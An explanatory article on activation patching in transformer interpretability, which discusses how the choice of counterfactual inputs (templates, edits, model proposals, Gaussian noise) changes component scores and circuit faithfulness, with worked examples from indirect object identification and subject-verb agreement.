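# How the choice of counterfactual inputs shapes conclusions about model components

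## What a counterfactual test of a component measures

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network by working out what its internal parts compute. Reading the network's weights is rarely enough, so researchers run experiments. In activation patching, they run the network on one input and then on a second that differs in some chosen way, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. If it does, the part that produced the value is related to the difference between the inputs. The second input is called counterfactual because it supplies the value the part would have had if the text had been different. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) still treats this several-year-old technique as the primary tool for tracing a behaviour to particular parts of a model.

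Researchers can get the counterfactual input from a grammar template, a human editor, another language model, or a search for failures. Some do without one and add random noise instead. The conclusion about the component can change with the source.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research is on transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to these vectors, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one token's position and add it to the vector at another. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks within the model) process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.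 The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. It is tiny by current standards, which makes it practical to study part by part. Here, a component is any part whose output a researcher can read and replace: a head, an MLP block, a single neuron, or a direction in one of the model's vectors.

### Two small tasks

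Two tasks recur in this literature. In the first, indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and generated sentences from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. On over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure gives the answer: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. IOI is still used partly because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and because the template varies along controlled dimensions.

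The second task is subject-verb agreement. After "The key to the cabinets", an English speaker writes "is", because the verb agrees with "key". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinets", would write "are". Linguists call such a noun an attractor. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) built counterfactual inputs by changing only the number of the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinets". They then set individual neurons to the values those neurons would have had on the changed input. From this one kind of change, they drew the fairly strong conclusion, typical of the field, that GPT-2 has two distinct agreement mechanisms, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

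### Patching, step by step

The base input is the sentence about Mary and John. The counterfactual input changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that Mary gives the apple and the right answer becomes "John". Many papers call these the "clean" and "corrupted" inputs. The experiment needs three runs.

1. In the base run, the researcher runs the model on the base input and records the logits of "Mary" and "John".
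2. In the counterfactual run, the researcher runs the model on the counterfactual input, records the same two logits, and saves the output of the component under study.
3. In the patched run, the researcher runs the model on the base input again but overwrites that one component's output with the saved value. Everything later in the network recomputes from there.

The usual output metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base run gives "Mary" 16.0 and "John" 12.5, a difference of +3.5. (The average that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small was 3.56.) The counterfactual run gives −3.5. The researcher patches one attention head, and the difference drops to +2.1. That is a change of 1.4 out of a possible 7.0, so the head accounts for 20% of the gap. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices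 of Activation Patching in Language Models*, always divide by the full gap, which puts most scores between 0 and 1. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every other component of interest and averages over many pairs of inputs.

Some components raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" alike, because the sentence needs a name in that slot. These components can raise the probability of "Mary", but their effect cancels out in the logit difference, which leaves the components that choose between the two names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise computing several metrics and trust the logit difference most where they disagree. They also warn that if a run starts out strongly favouring the wrong name, a patch that merely damages the model will weaken that preference and make the logit difference look as if it had improved.

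### Needed and enough

The patched run above put a counterfactual value into the base run. If this breaks the behaviour, the component's original value was necessary for it. A researcher can also do the reverse, running the model on the counterfactual input and inserting a value from the base run. If the model outputs "Mary" again, that value was enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction noising and the second denoising, though neither requires random noise.

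Noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose components A and B feed a third, and the model gives the right answer only if both carry their base values. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Restoring only one doesn't recover the behaviour, because the other still carries its counterfactual value, so denoising misses both. If either base value is enough for the right answer, denoising identifies both components and noising misses them.

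| How A and B combine | Counterfactual value into the base run | Base value into the counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | A and B each show an effect | Neither shows an effect |
| Either enough (OR) | Neither shows an effect | A and B each show an effect |

A component's position in the network also affects the result. The guide imagines a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". With random English words as the counterfactual input, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the two word vectors, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's base value already includes the result of the earlier computation, so inserting it restores the answer and the test misses the head. A component can therefore be enough to restore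 the answer because it sits downstream of the parts that did the computing.

Something close to the OR case occurs in real models. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output, then disabled all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads copied the name instead. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares the problem to two children who throw rocks at the same bottle. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so an investigator who removes one rock at a time will conclude that neither child broke it. Mueller recommends patching in both directions, but concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated exact, simultaneous redundancy of this kind in a large language model. The backup heads are slightly different because they take over only after the first set fails.

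### Circuits and faithfulness

Single components rarely explain a behaviour, so researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out the task. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads. To test such a claim, a researcher leaves the circuit alone, overwrites (or "ablates") everything outside it, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. That quantity is the circuit's faithfulness:

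f = (m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Here m is the output metric, usually the logit difference. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than a model with every component ablated, and a score of 1 means it matches the full model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) used this ratio with each component's average value as the replacement. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses the same ratio but takes the replacement values from a counterfactual input.

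With replacements of that kind, the counterfactual input appears in more places in the formula than one might expect. We write x for the base input and x′ for the counterfactual.

- m(full model) is the ordinary model's score on x, and x′ plays no part in it.
- m(all ablated) is the score when every component takes its x′ value. That is just the ordinary model's score on x′, and it appears both above and below the line.
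- m(circuit) comes from a hybrid run, in which the circuit computes from x while everything around it is frozen at x′.

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) gives the formula in this form, with the score on the counterfactual input in both the numerator and the denominator.

Changing only the counterfactual can substantially change a circuit's measured faithfulness. In the earlier example, the full model scores +3.5 on the base sentence and −3.5 on the counterfactual. If the circuit alone scores +2.1, its faithfulness is 5.6 / 7.0, or 0.8. If a third person, Bob, gives the apple in the counterfactual instead, neither Mary nor John occurs twice, so the model might have no preference between them and score 0. In that case, if the circuit still scored +2.1, its faithfulness would be 2.1 / 3.5, or 0.6. In practice the circuit's own score would also change, because its surroundings have changed.

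Published scores vary about this much when the test changes. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced everything outside it with average values from sentences with three unrelated names. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit with other reasonable choices, such as cutting individual connections instead of whole heads, or taking values from one sentence instead of an average. Some scores fell below 0% and others rose above 100%. Miller and colleagues also point out that restoring the circuit's values during a counterfactual run is a looser test than overwriting everything outside the circuit during a base run. Overwriting forces all information about the base input through the circuit, while restoring lets some of it travel along connections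 that the circuit does not include.

### Where the second input comes from

A patching experiment can detect only what differs between its two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them will find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that detect that the person is a political leader or make the answer a country, because those components have the same output in both runs and swapping it changes nothing.

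Miller and colleagues show the same effect in a tiny transformer compiled from a written algorithm, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections carries only token positions. These are the same across inputs, so replacing the connection's value with a counterfactual one has no effect, and the connection is left out of the circuit. Setting the value to zero removes the position information and makes the model fail, so the connection must be included. Both circuits are valid, but for different questions, and the researcher's choice of replacement value determines which question is being tested.

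With the IOI sentence there are many replacements to pick from. Each row below changes only names, and each tests for something different.

| Names in the counterfactual (base: Mary and John … John) | Right answer | What differs from the base input |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is right, and where it stands |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is right, but not where it stands |
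| John and Mary … John | Mary | Only where the right name stands |
| Mary and John … Bob | None | Whether any name occurs twice |

MIB supplies eight counterfactuals for every IOI sentence and uses the kind in the last row to evaluate circuits. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent", and that choosing the right name over a random one is a different task from producing the right name. They therefore fix the pairing in advance, so that everyone who uses the benchmark runs the same test. This makes scores comparable, but it does not show that the chosen pairing was the right one for learning what a component does.

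Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to keep track of what a prompt changes, to use narrow changes when exploring and a wide range of them when confirming a circuit, and to treat every result as a claim about the prompts that produced it. This sensible advice assumes that the researcher already has prompts to choose from. Activation patching uses a second input but does not specify where it should come from. In practice, some rule, person or model selects the counterfactual inputs x′ for a base input x and determines how often each one appears. The resulting distribution over counterfactual inputs is called the proposal distribution, written q(x′|x).

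## What "nearby" can mean and how the choice enters the result

Researchers usually choose a counterfactual input near the base input, rather than drawing one at random from all possible text, so that little differs between the two runs and a change in the output has few possible explanations. The paired prompts in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) are typical. They have the same format and length and differ only in one fact or rule, so the experimenters can attribute any change in the output to that difference.

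"Near" has at least five meanings in this work, though, and they can rank the same candidates in opposite orders.

### Words, probabilities and factors

The simplest measure counts edited words. Mueller pairs "The manager" with "The managers", which changes one word and changes the correct verb from "is" to "are". Small edits also tend to keep the two inputs aligned, so that a value saved at the fourth token of one run goes into the fourth token of the other. But a word count doesn't reflect which word changed, so an edit that changes the correct answer can count as nearer than one that doesn't. In the sentence about Mary, John and the apple, making Mary the giver edits one word and reverses the correct answer, while exchanging "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause edits two words and leaves the answer the same.

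A second measure is probability. The researcher hides a word and has a language model propose substitutes that are likely in that context. This keeps out garbled sentences, but a word can be likely because it agrees with the words left visible. If the verb "is" stays visible, most of the likely nouns are singular, so a plural noun counts as "far away" even when the researcher wants to vary grammatical number.

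A researcher can instead change one factor and hold the rest fixed, which is probably what most people mean by a minimal counterfactual. This requires knowing which factors matter and having a way to vary one of them alone. Even "key" and "keys" differ in spelling and frequency as well as in number. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a harder case, in which every available pair of texts that differs in sentiment also differs in topic. No analysis of those pairs can separate a representation of sentiment from one of topic. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

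### Causal scrubbing

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the hypothesis under test determines which inputs count as nearby. Two inputs are interchangeable for a component if, under the hypothesis, the component represents the same thing on both, even if the inputs have no words in common.

The researcher first writes the hypothesis in three parts: a diagram of the model's computation, a simpler diagram of what its parts supposedly compute, and a mapping from the simpler diagram to the model. Any part of the model that the mapping leaves out is unimportant under the hypothesis.

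Redwood Research illustrates this with a toy model that takes three numbers and has internal parts A, B, C and D. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether either test succeeded. C and the third number are irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so the researcher may run the model on one input with A's output from the other. D's output may also be swapped, because at least one test succeeds on each input. B's output may not, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. C's output may come from any input.

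The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run, working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
2. Start at the output and list the parts that feed directly into it.
3. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, draw a random input on which that part should represent the same thing as on the reference input. Repeat the procedure for whatever feeds into that part, with the newly drawn input as the reference.
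4. For the parts that do not matter, draw one random input and use their values on it.
5. Compute the output from the assembled values.

The researcher averages the model's performance over many such runs and compares it with the untouched model's. If the hypothesis is right, the shuffling should not lower performance.

In practice, the method usually lowers the model's performance. Redwood Research tried it on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses balances. Testing two different pairs of claims about its attention heads preserved 88% and 84% of the performance, and testing all three claims together preserved 72%. Testing the most detailed hypothesis mixed values from up to 51 inputs in one run. The group also studied induction, in which a model predicts "B" after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. A simple hypothesis for a two-layer model recovered only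 35% of the performance, and a revised one recovered 86%.

For a component that matters, q(x′|x) under this rule is uniform over all dataset inputs that are equivalent to x under the hypothesis, so the researcher cannot hand-pick counterfactuals that favour the hypothesis. Redwood Research also argues that values from other inputs test the right claim, which is usually that the component carries no relevant information about this particular input. Setting the component to zero, or to its average, tests the stronger claim that the model can work without the component. A value from a random other input keeps the component's normal range of behaviour and removes only the link to the current input.

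The rule still depends on the dataset. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about texts with a certain first name at token positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain last name at 13, 46 and 234. The web probably contains only one such text, so there is nothing to swap it with. Matches must also be exact, which rules out swaps between inputs that are only close on some continuous feature. More seriously, the algorithm cannot distinguish properties that always occur together in the data. For example, if the subject is the noun nearest the verb in every sentence of the dataset, the hypotheses "this head tracks the subject" and "this head tracks the nearest noun" produce the same swaps and get the same score.

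### Closeness inside the network

In the fifth meaning, an intervention is near if the patched vector falls among the internal vectors that the network produces on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this kind of closeness does not follow from the other kinds.

Their proof can be illustrated with a network whose natural vectors for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the disc's centre, one natural vector lies at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). If a researcher patches a single neuron, replacing the second coordinate of the first vector with that of the second, the result is (r, r). This lies r√2 from the centre, about 41% beyond the edge of the disc. With enough patches, the same method produces vectors outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with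 the coordinate axes.

Grant and colleagues also found this in practice when they examined three popular ways of intervening on a model's vectors. For all three, the distribution of altered vectors differed from the natural distribution by more than sets of natural vectors differ from each other. Grant and colleagues note that this does not make the methods invalid.

### Lewis and the closest world

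Philosophers faced the problem of nearness well before interpretability researchers did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes the most popular analysis of sentences like "If I had struck this match, it would have lit". On that analysis, the sentence is true if the match lights in all the closest possible worlds in which I strike it, where a possible world is a complete way that things might have been. Mueller traces interpretability's working notion of a cause to David Lewis, one of the philosophers who developed this analysis.

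For Lewis, close worlds are similar worlds, and similarity depends on context. *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis, 1979) gives the example of Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. Someone discussing Caesar's ruthlessness holds the weapons of the 1950s fixed and concludes that he would have used the atom bomb, while someone discussing his military habits holds those fixed and concludes that he would have used catapults. Either answer can be right, though not both at once, because which world is closer depends on what is held fixed. Lewis regarded this as a merit of the analysis because he thought counterfactual sentences are vague in the same way.

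The same thing happens when we ask what a component would have output on "The key to the cabinet is" if the subject had been plural. One person changes only "key". Another also changes "is" to "are" to keep the sentence grammatical. A third might change "cabinet" too, because several keys suggest several cabinets. Each version stays close to the original in some respect.

Lewis tried to settle the matter by finding the correct weights for the different respects of similarity, in response to an objection from the philosopher Kit Fine. Suppose that Nixon had a button that launched nuclear missiles and never pressed it. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it, the signal fails in the wire, and no war follows is much more like ours than a world in ruins. If the closest world is the most similar one, the sentence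 is false.

Lewis replied with a ranking:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the facts match exactly.
3. Avoid even small violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in the facts.

Both worlds need one small violation to get the button pressed. The world with the failed signal needs another small violation to stop the missiles, which gains only approximate similarity to the actual world because Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button. So the world with the war is closer, and the sentence is true after all.

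Lewis arrived at the ranking by starting from counterfactual sentences that people already accept and looking for a similarity relation that would make them true. That is reasonable when everyone agrees on the answer, as with Nixon and the button. But a researcher who patches a component is trying to find out what the component does, so they can't choose a measure of nearness by checking that it gives the right result.

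Lewis's ranking did not settle the question for philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Sidney Morgenbesser in which you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. Most people accept that you would have won if you had bet. Accepting this means holding the coin's landing fixed, but Lewis's ranking gives little or no weight to such facts. The entry also reports a formal argument by Michael Morreau based on Arrow's theorem, which shows that several rankings cannot be combined into one while meeting a few reasonable-looking conditions. Morreau applies it to similarity between worlds, but anyone trying to merge word count, fluency and sameness of meaning into a single nearness score would face a similar problem.

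Another reason to distrust intuitive similarity for networks is that a language model may well respond to features of text that a human reader would dismiss. Lewis points out that some respects of comparison count for nothing. For example, nobody comparing Wittgenstein with Heidegger considers the ratio of vowels to consonants in their writings.

### Specifying the change directly

The main alternative is the interventionist account, associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. You draw a diagram with arrows showing which variables depend on which. To find out what would happen if a variable had a different value, you cut the arrows leading into it, set the value, and recompute every variable that depends on it, without searching for the closest world.

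Activation patching does this almost literally, with a component's output as the variable. It gives researchers more control than economists and doctors usually have over what they study.

The account also shows what can go wrong when a researcher varies a property of the text, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward sets four conditions on an intervention that tests whether X affects Y. The intervention must fully determine X, must not affect Y except through X, must not share a cause with Y that reaches Y by some other route, and must leave the other causes of Y as they were. A doctor who hands out a pill can violate the second condition, because patients may recover from the expectation of treatment even if the drug does nothing. An edit to a sentence can fail in a similar way if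 it changes more than the researcher intended.

Interventionists also demand more evidence for a general claim. Suppose that Y equals 3 only when X is exactly 1.5, and that X is in fact 1.5. The statement "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is true on Lewis's account, because the closest world in which X lies in that range is the actual one, but false on the interventionist account, because other values in the range give a different Y. The claim "this component tracks the number of the subject" also covers a range. A single nearest counterfactual cannot establish it, because it applies to every edit that changes the subject's number and every edit that leaves the number unchanged.

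This is a better framework than overall similarity, but it does not remove the choice. Researchers still have to decide which variables go in the diagram, what value to set, and in what circumstances. "Set the component to its value on x′" is a complete instruction only once x′ is fixed. The framework makes the choice visible, and Joshi and colleagues would have researchers state explicitly the exact quantity they want to estimate and the class of interventions that would reveal it.

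### The score belongs to the component and q together

That quantity is easy to write down. Let M(x) be the component's value when the model runs on x. Let Y(x, m) be the output metric when the model runs on x with the component set to m. The component's score is then

score(M, q) = average over x, and over x′ drawn from q(x′|x), of [Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))]

The term Y(x, M(x)) is the base run, and Y(x, M(x′)) is the patched run. In the previous section's invented example, patching one head moved the logit difference from +3.5 to +2.1, so that pair contributes −1.4. The minus sign means that the replacement reduced the logit difference in favor of the right answer.

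Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, start from this formula and conclude that a component's estimated importance depends on the joint distribution of base inputs and counterfactuals, and is "not a fixed property of the component". A report that a head has a score of −1.4 is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies that distribution.

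The score is an average over the inputs that q proposes, so an x′ that q never proposes contributes nothing, however strongly the component would have responded to it. If 70% of the proposals have an average effect of a and the other 30% have an average effect of b, the score is 0.7a + 0.3b, and the two groups cannot be identified from the score alone. Positive and negative effects can also cancel, so individual effects may be large even when the score is near zero.

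Collecting more data does not remove the result's dependence on how the counterfactual is defined. Méloux and colleagues distinguish two kinds of instability, the variance that comes from a finite sample of inputs and the sensitivity to the experimenter's definition of the counterfactual. A larger sample reduces only the variance. It brings the estimate closer to the true average under q, but if q was a poor choice, that average is the wrong quantity to measure.

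The choice of counterfactual inputs also affects which circuit is found, since most automatic methods build a circuit by scoring connections and keeping those with high scores. But different circuits don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the words in a copying task were and got circuits with different connections. In the four largest of the five models they studied, a core shared by most of these circuits still recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

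### Three counterfactuals for one sentence

The base sentence is again "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". We can edit it in three ways. The first edit changes which name is repeated, so that Mary gives the apple. The second replaces both names but keeps the pattern, so that Alice and Tom go to the store and Tom gives the apple. The third replaces the object, so that John gives an orange.

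The table shows how these edits would affect three imaginary components, each of which does one simple job.

| Edit | Right answer | Component that outputs the right name | Component that signals whether the first or second name is repeated | Component that signals that some name is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name swapped | John | Value changes | Value changes | Value stays the same |
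| All names replaced | Alice | Value changes | Value stays the same | Value stays the same |
| Object replaced | Mary | Value stays the same | Value stays the same | Value stays the same |

Swapping the repeated name tests which components help the model decide between Mary and John. Replacing all the names instead tests which components carry the identity of particular people rather than their places in the sentence. The second name is the repeated one in both the original and the altered sentence, so this test misses the component that signals which name is repeated, although the model may rely on it heavily.

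Replacing the object tests whether the choice between Mary and John depends on what John is giving away. The simple procedure for this task does not use the object, so the edit works as a control, and a sizeable effect would be worth following up. But a researcher who used only this edit would find almost no effect and might conclude that the model has no components for the task.

Every version of the sentence repeats a name, so none of the three edits reveals the component that signals a repetition. The number of words an edit changes also doesn't indicate which components it reveals, since swapping the repeated name and replacing the object each change one word.

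### An invented example

In this invented example, a component outputs +1 if the last noun before the verb is singular and −1 if it is plural. Any change in the component's output changes the output metric by the same amount. A researcher wrongly believes that the component tracks the grammatical subject.

The researcher tests this belief with counterfactuals from five sources. They average the absolute values of the effects so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

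| Source of counterfactuals | Example | Average size of effect | What a true subject tracker would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template without a second noun | "The key" → "The keys" | 2 | 2 |
| Template that flips only the subject, with another noun in between | "The key to the cabinets" → "The keys to the cabinets" | 0 | 2 |
| Masked language model with the verb in view, which proposes a plural noun 5% of the time | "The [hidden] is rusty" → usually another singular noun | 0.1 | 0.1 |
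| Human editors who flip both nouns in 30% of edits and only the subject in the rest | "The key to the cabinet" → sometimes "The keys to the cabinets" | 0.6 | 2 |
| Search that flips only the noun in between | "The key to the cabinet" → "The key to the cabinets" | 2 | 0 |

The component is the same in every row, but depending on the source, the researcher could report that it tracks the subject perfectly, ignores the subject when another noun intervenes, hardly matters, or tracks the subject weakly. Only the second of these is close to the truth.

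In the template with no second noun, the subject is also the nearest noun, so a component that tracks the nearest noun behaves exactly as a subject tracker would. Testing more sentences from this template won't reveal the difference. This is a coverage gap, meaning that the proposal distribution never, or hardly ever, produces inputs that would distinguish the two explanations.

The masked model has a different coverage gap. It has "is" in its input, so 95% of its proposals are singular nouns, which leave the component at +1. The other 5% change the output by 2, so the average change is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. This average is small because the masked model rarely proposes a plural, and it shouldn't be read as evidence that the component is weak. Splitting the results by whether the noun's number changed would recover the full effect of 2. But only about fifty in a thousand proposals would be useful,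 and they still wouldn't show whether the component responds to the subject or to the nearest noun.

The editors' 0.6 comes from confounded edits, which change a second property along with the one under study. The effect is 0 for the 70% of edits that flip only the subject and 2 for the 30% that flip both nouns, so the average is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. In Woodward's terms, the edits that flip both nouns disturb another cause of the output. The average makes the component seem to track the subject somewhat, when the whole effect comes from the other noun. Here too, splitting the results would help, but only if someone notices that the second noun changed. That is easy with two nouns and much harder in a paragraph that an editor has rewritten freely.

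The search does best in this example because it produces an effect of 2 where the researcher's belief predicts 0. One clear case like this refutes the belief in its general form. The researcher can't infer from it how often the problem arises in ordinary text, because the search was designed to find failures.

The last way to go wrong is to put the network in an off-distribution state, an internal state it would not reach on the inputs it normally receives. The crudest way to do this is to replace the component's value with its average. Over equal numbers of singular and plural nouns, +1 and −1 average to 0, which this component never outputs. The network's training did not determine what the later layers should do with a 0 there.

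Patching can put a network in a state that no ordinary sentence produces, even when the original and counterfactual sentences are both grammatical. Suppose a second component duplicates the first, so the pair outputs either (+1, +1) or (−1, −1) on every ordinary sentence. If the researcher patches only the first component, with a value from a plural sentence, the pair becomes (−1, +1), which no ordinary sentence produces even though each value is normal on its own.

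Whether this does any harm depends on the later layers and on what the researcher wants to claim. If the next layer uses only the first component, the mismatch doesn't affect the output. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless, but note that a change that cancels out in the final output can still undermine a claim about the steps in between. But suppose a later neuron activates only when the two components disagree, and raises the logit of "are". The patch then pushes the output towards "are", as the researcher predicted. The researcher would count this as confirmation, even though the effect came through a pathway that the network never uses on real text. Grant and colleagues built synthetic networks in which this happens, and others in which the patch changes behaviour in a way that the experiment doesn't detect.

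As a partial remedy, they add a training penalty that pulls the altered vectors back towards natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence without making the interventions less accurate. They present it as an initial step, and it applies to methods that learn which direction in the vector to alter. Copying a head's output from one run to another involves no training, so the penalty can't be used there, and researchers have to check separately whether the network ever reaches the resulting state.

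## Random noise compared with swapped words

Some researchers create the counterfactual input by adding random numbers to the vectors that represent the base input's key words, instead of writing a second sentence. The result isn't text, so it is a "nearby" input only in a loose sense.

### How noise corruption works

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, stores facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". Before its first layer, the model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. The experiment again needs three runs.

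1. In the base run, the researcher runs the model on the prompt and saves its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embedding of every token in the subject's name. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
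3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts one saved vector back, at one token position and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that vector matters for recalling the fact.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name.

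Noise of this size is a large disturbance, which a rough calculation can show. GPT-2 XL's vectors have 1,600 entries. If a typical entry of an embedding lies about one standard deviation σ from zero, the embedding has length σ√1600, or 40σ, and the noise has length 120σ. Random vectors with this many entries are nearly perpendicular, so the sum has length √(40² + 120²)σ, about 126σ. The cosine of the angle between the original and corrupted embeddings is then 40/126, or 0.32, where 1 would mean the same direction. The first layer therefore receives mostly random input, unlike anything in the model's training.

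Noise is more convenient than swapping words because it works on any prompt, whereas a swap needs a suitable replacement with the same number of tokens. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studies how language models weigh an analyst's claims, still uses noise of three standard deviations, averaged over ten random draws. The noise corrupts the analyst's entire presentation, and writing a matched substitute for a passage that long would take a lot of work.

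The disadvantage of noise is that a noised prompt has no right answer of its own. "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" has the answer "Kyoto", so a researcher who replaces the Eiffel Tower with the temple can measure the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Kyoto". With noise, the researcher has to get the second answer from somewhere else.

### The first systematic comparison

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda published what they believed was the first systematic study of how such choices affect activation patching. For factual recall, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, like the two about Paris and Kyoto. Each prompt served as the base input in one test and the counterfactual in another. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of 49%. Zhang and Nanda then restored the MLP outputs at the last token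 of the subject, five neighbouring layers at a time.

The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was not noticeable with swapped subjects. The highest value under noise was two to five times the highest value under swaps, depending on how many layers were restored together. Restoring one MLP block at a time gave a weak peak or none with both methods. The evidence that facts are stored in the middle layers therefore depends partly on using noise and partly on restoring several layers at once.

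As separate evidence, Meng and colleagues changed the model's output about a subject by editing the weights of one of these MLP blocks. But an edit can succeed by overriding a fact that the model stores elsewhere, so this doesn't establish where the fact was stored.

Part of the gap probably arises because the two methods test different things. As with the prompts about Merkel and Biden, swapping one landmark for another won't detect a component that recognises landmarks or makes the answer a city. Noise erases the whole subject, so restoring such a component can help recover the answer. These additional components could produce a higher peak under noise even if the noise did no damage to the rest of the network.

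Zhang and Nanda suspect that damage is also involved, and they looked for it in GPT-2 small using 500 prompts from the IOI task. In sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple, they either changed the second "John" to "Mary" or added noise to its embedding, and then restored one attention head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average head's. The first row of the table lists the heads they detected using the logit difference as the metric. Labels give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

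| Words corrupted | Heads detected with swapped names | Heads detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| The second "John" | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | The same seven, and 3.0 |
| "Mary" and the first "John" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0, 10.7, 11.10 | The same five |

Adding noise and swapping words give different results for only one head in that row, but for five heads when the metric is the probability of the right name. Every head in the table belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had published, so neither method produced an obvious false positive here.

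Wang and colleagues had found that head 0.10 helps with the task by signalling that a name occurs twice, but under noise, restoring it appeared to hurt the model's performance on two of the three metrics. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noised embedding directly, and its usual attention to the first "John" had largely disappeared.

Zhang and Nanda also examined the name movers, the heads that copy a name to the output. An attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens it reads. On the base sentences, the name movers gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.58. Swapping the name kept this pattern but reversed the roles of Mary and John. With random noise, the weight on "Mary" fell to 0.26, and the first "John" received 0.21.

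Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-inhibition heads, which make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. This recovered the whole logit difference in the swapped run (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 in the noised run. They infer that the noise had also corrupted other information reaching the name movers, which the S-inhibition heads could not correct.

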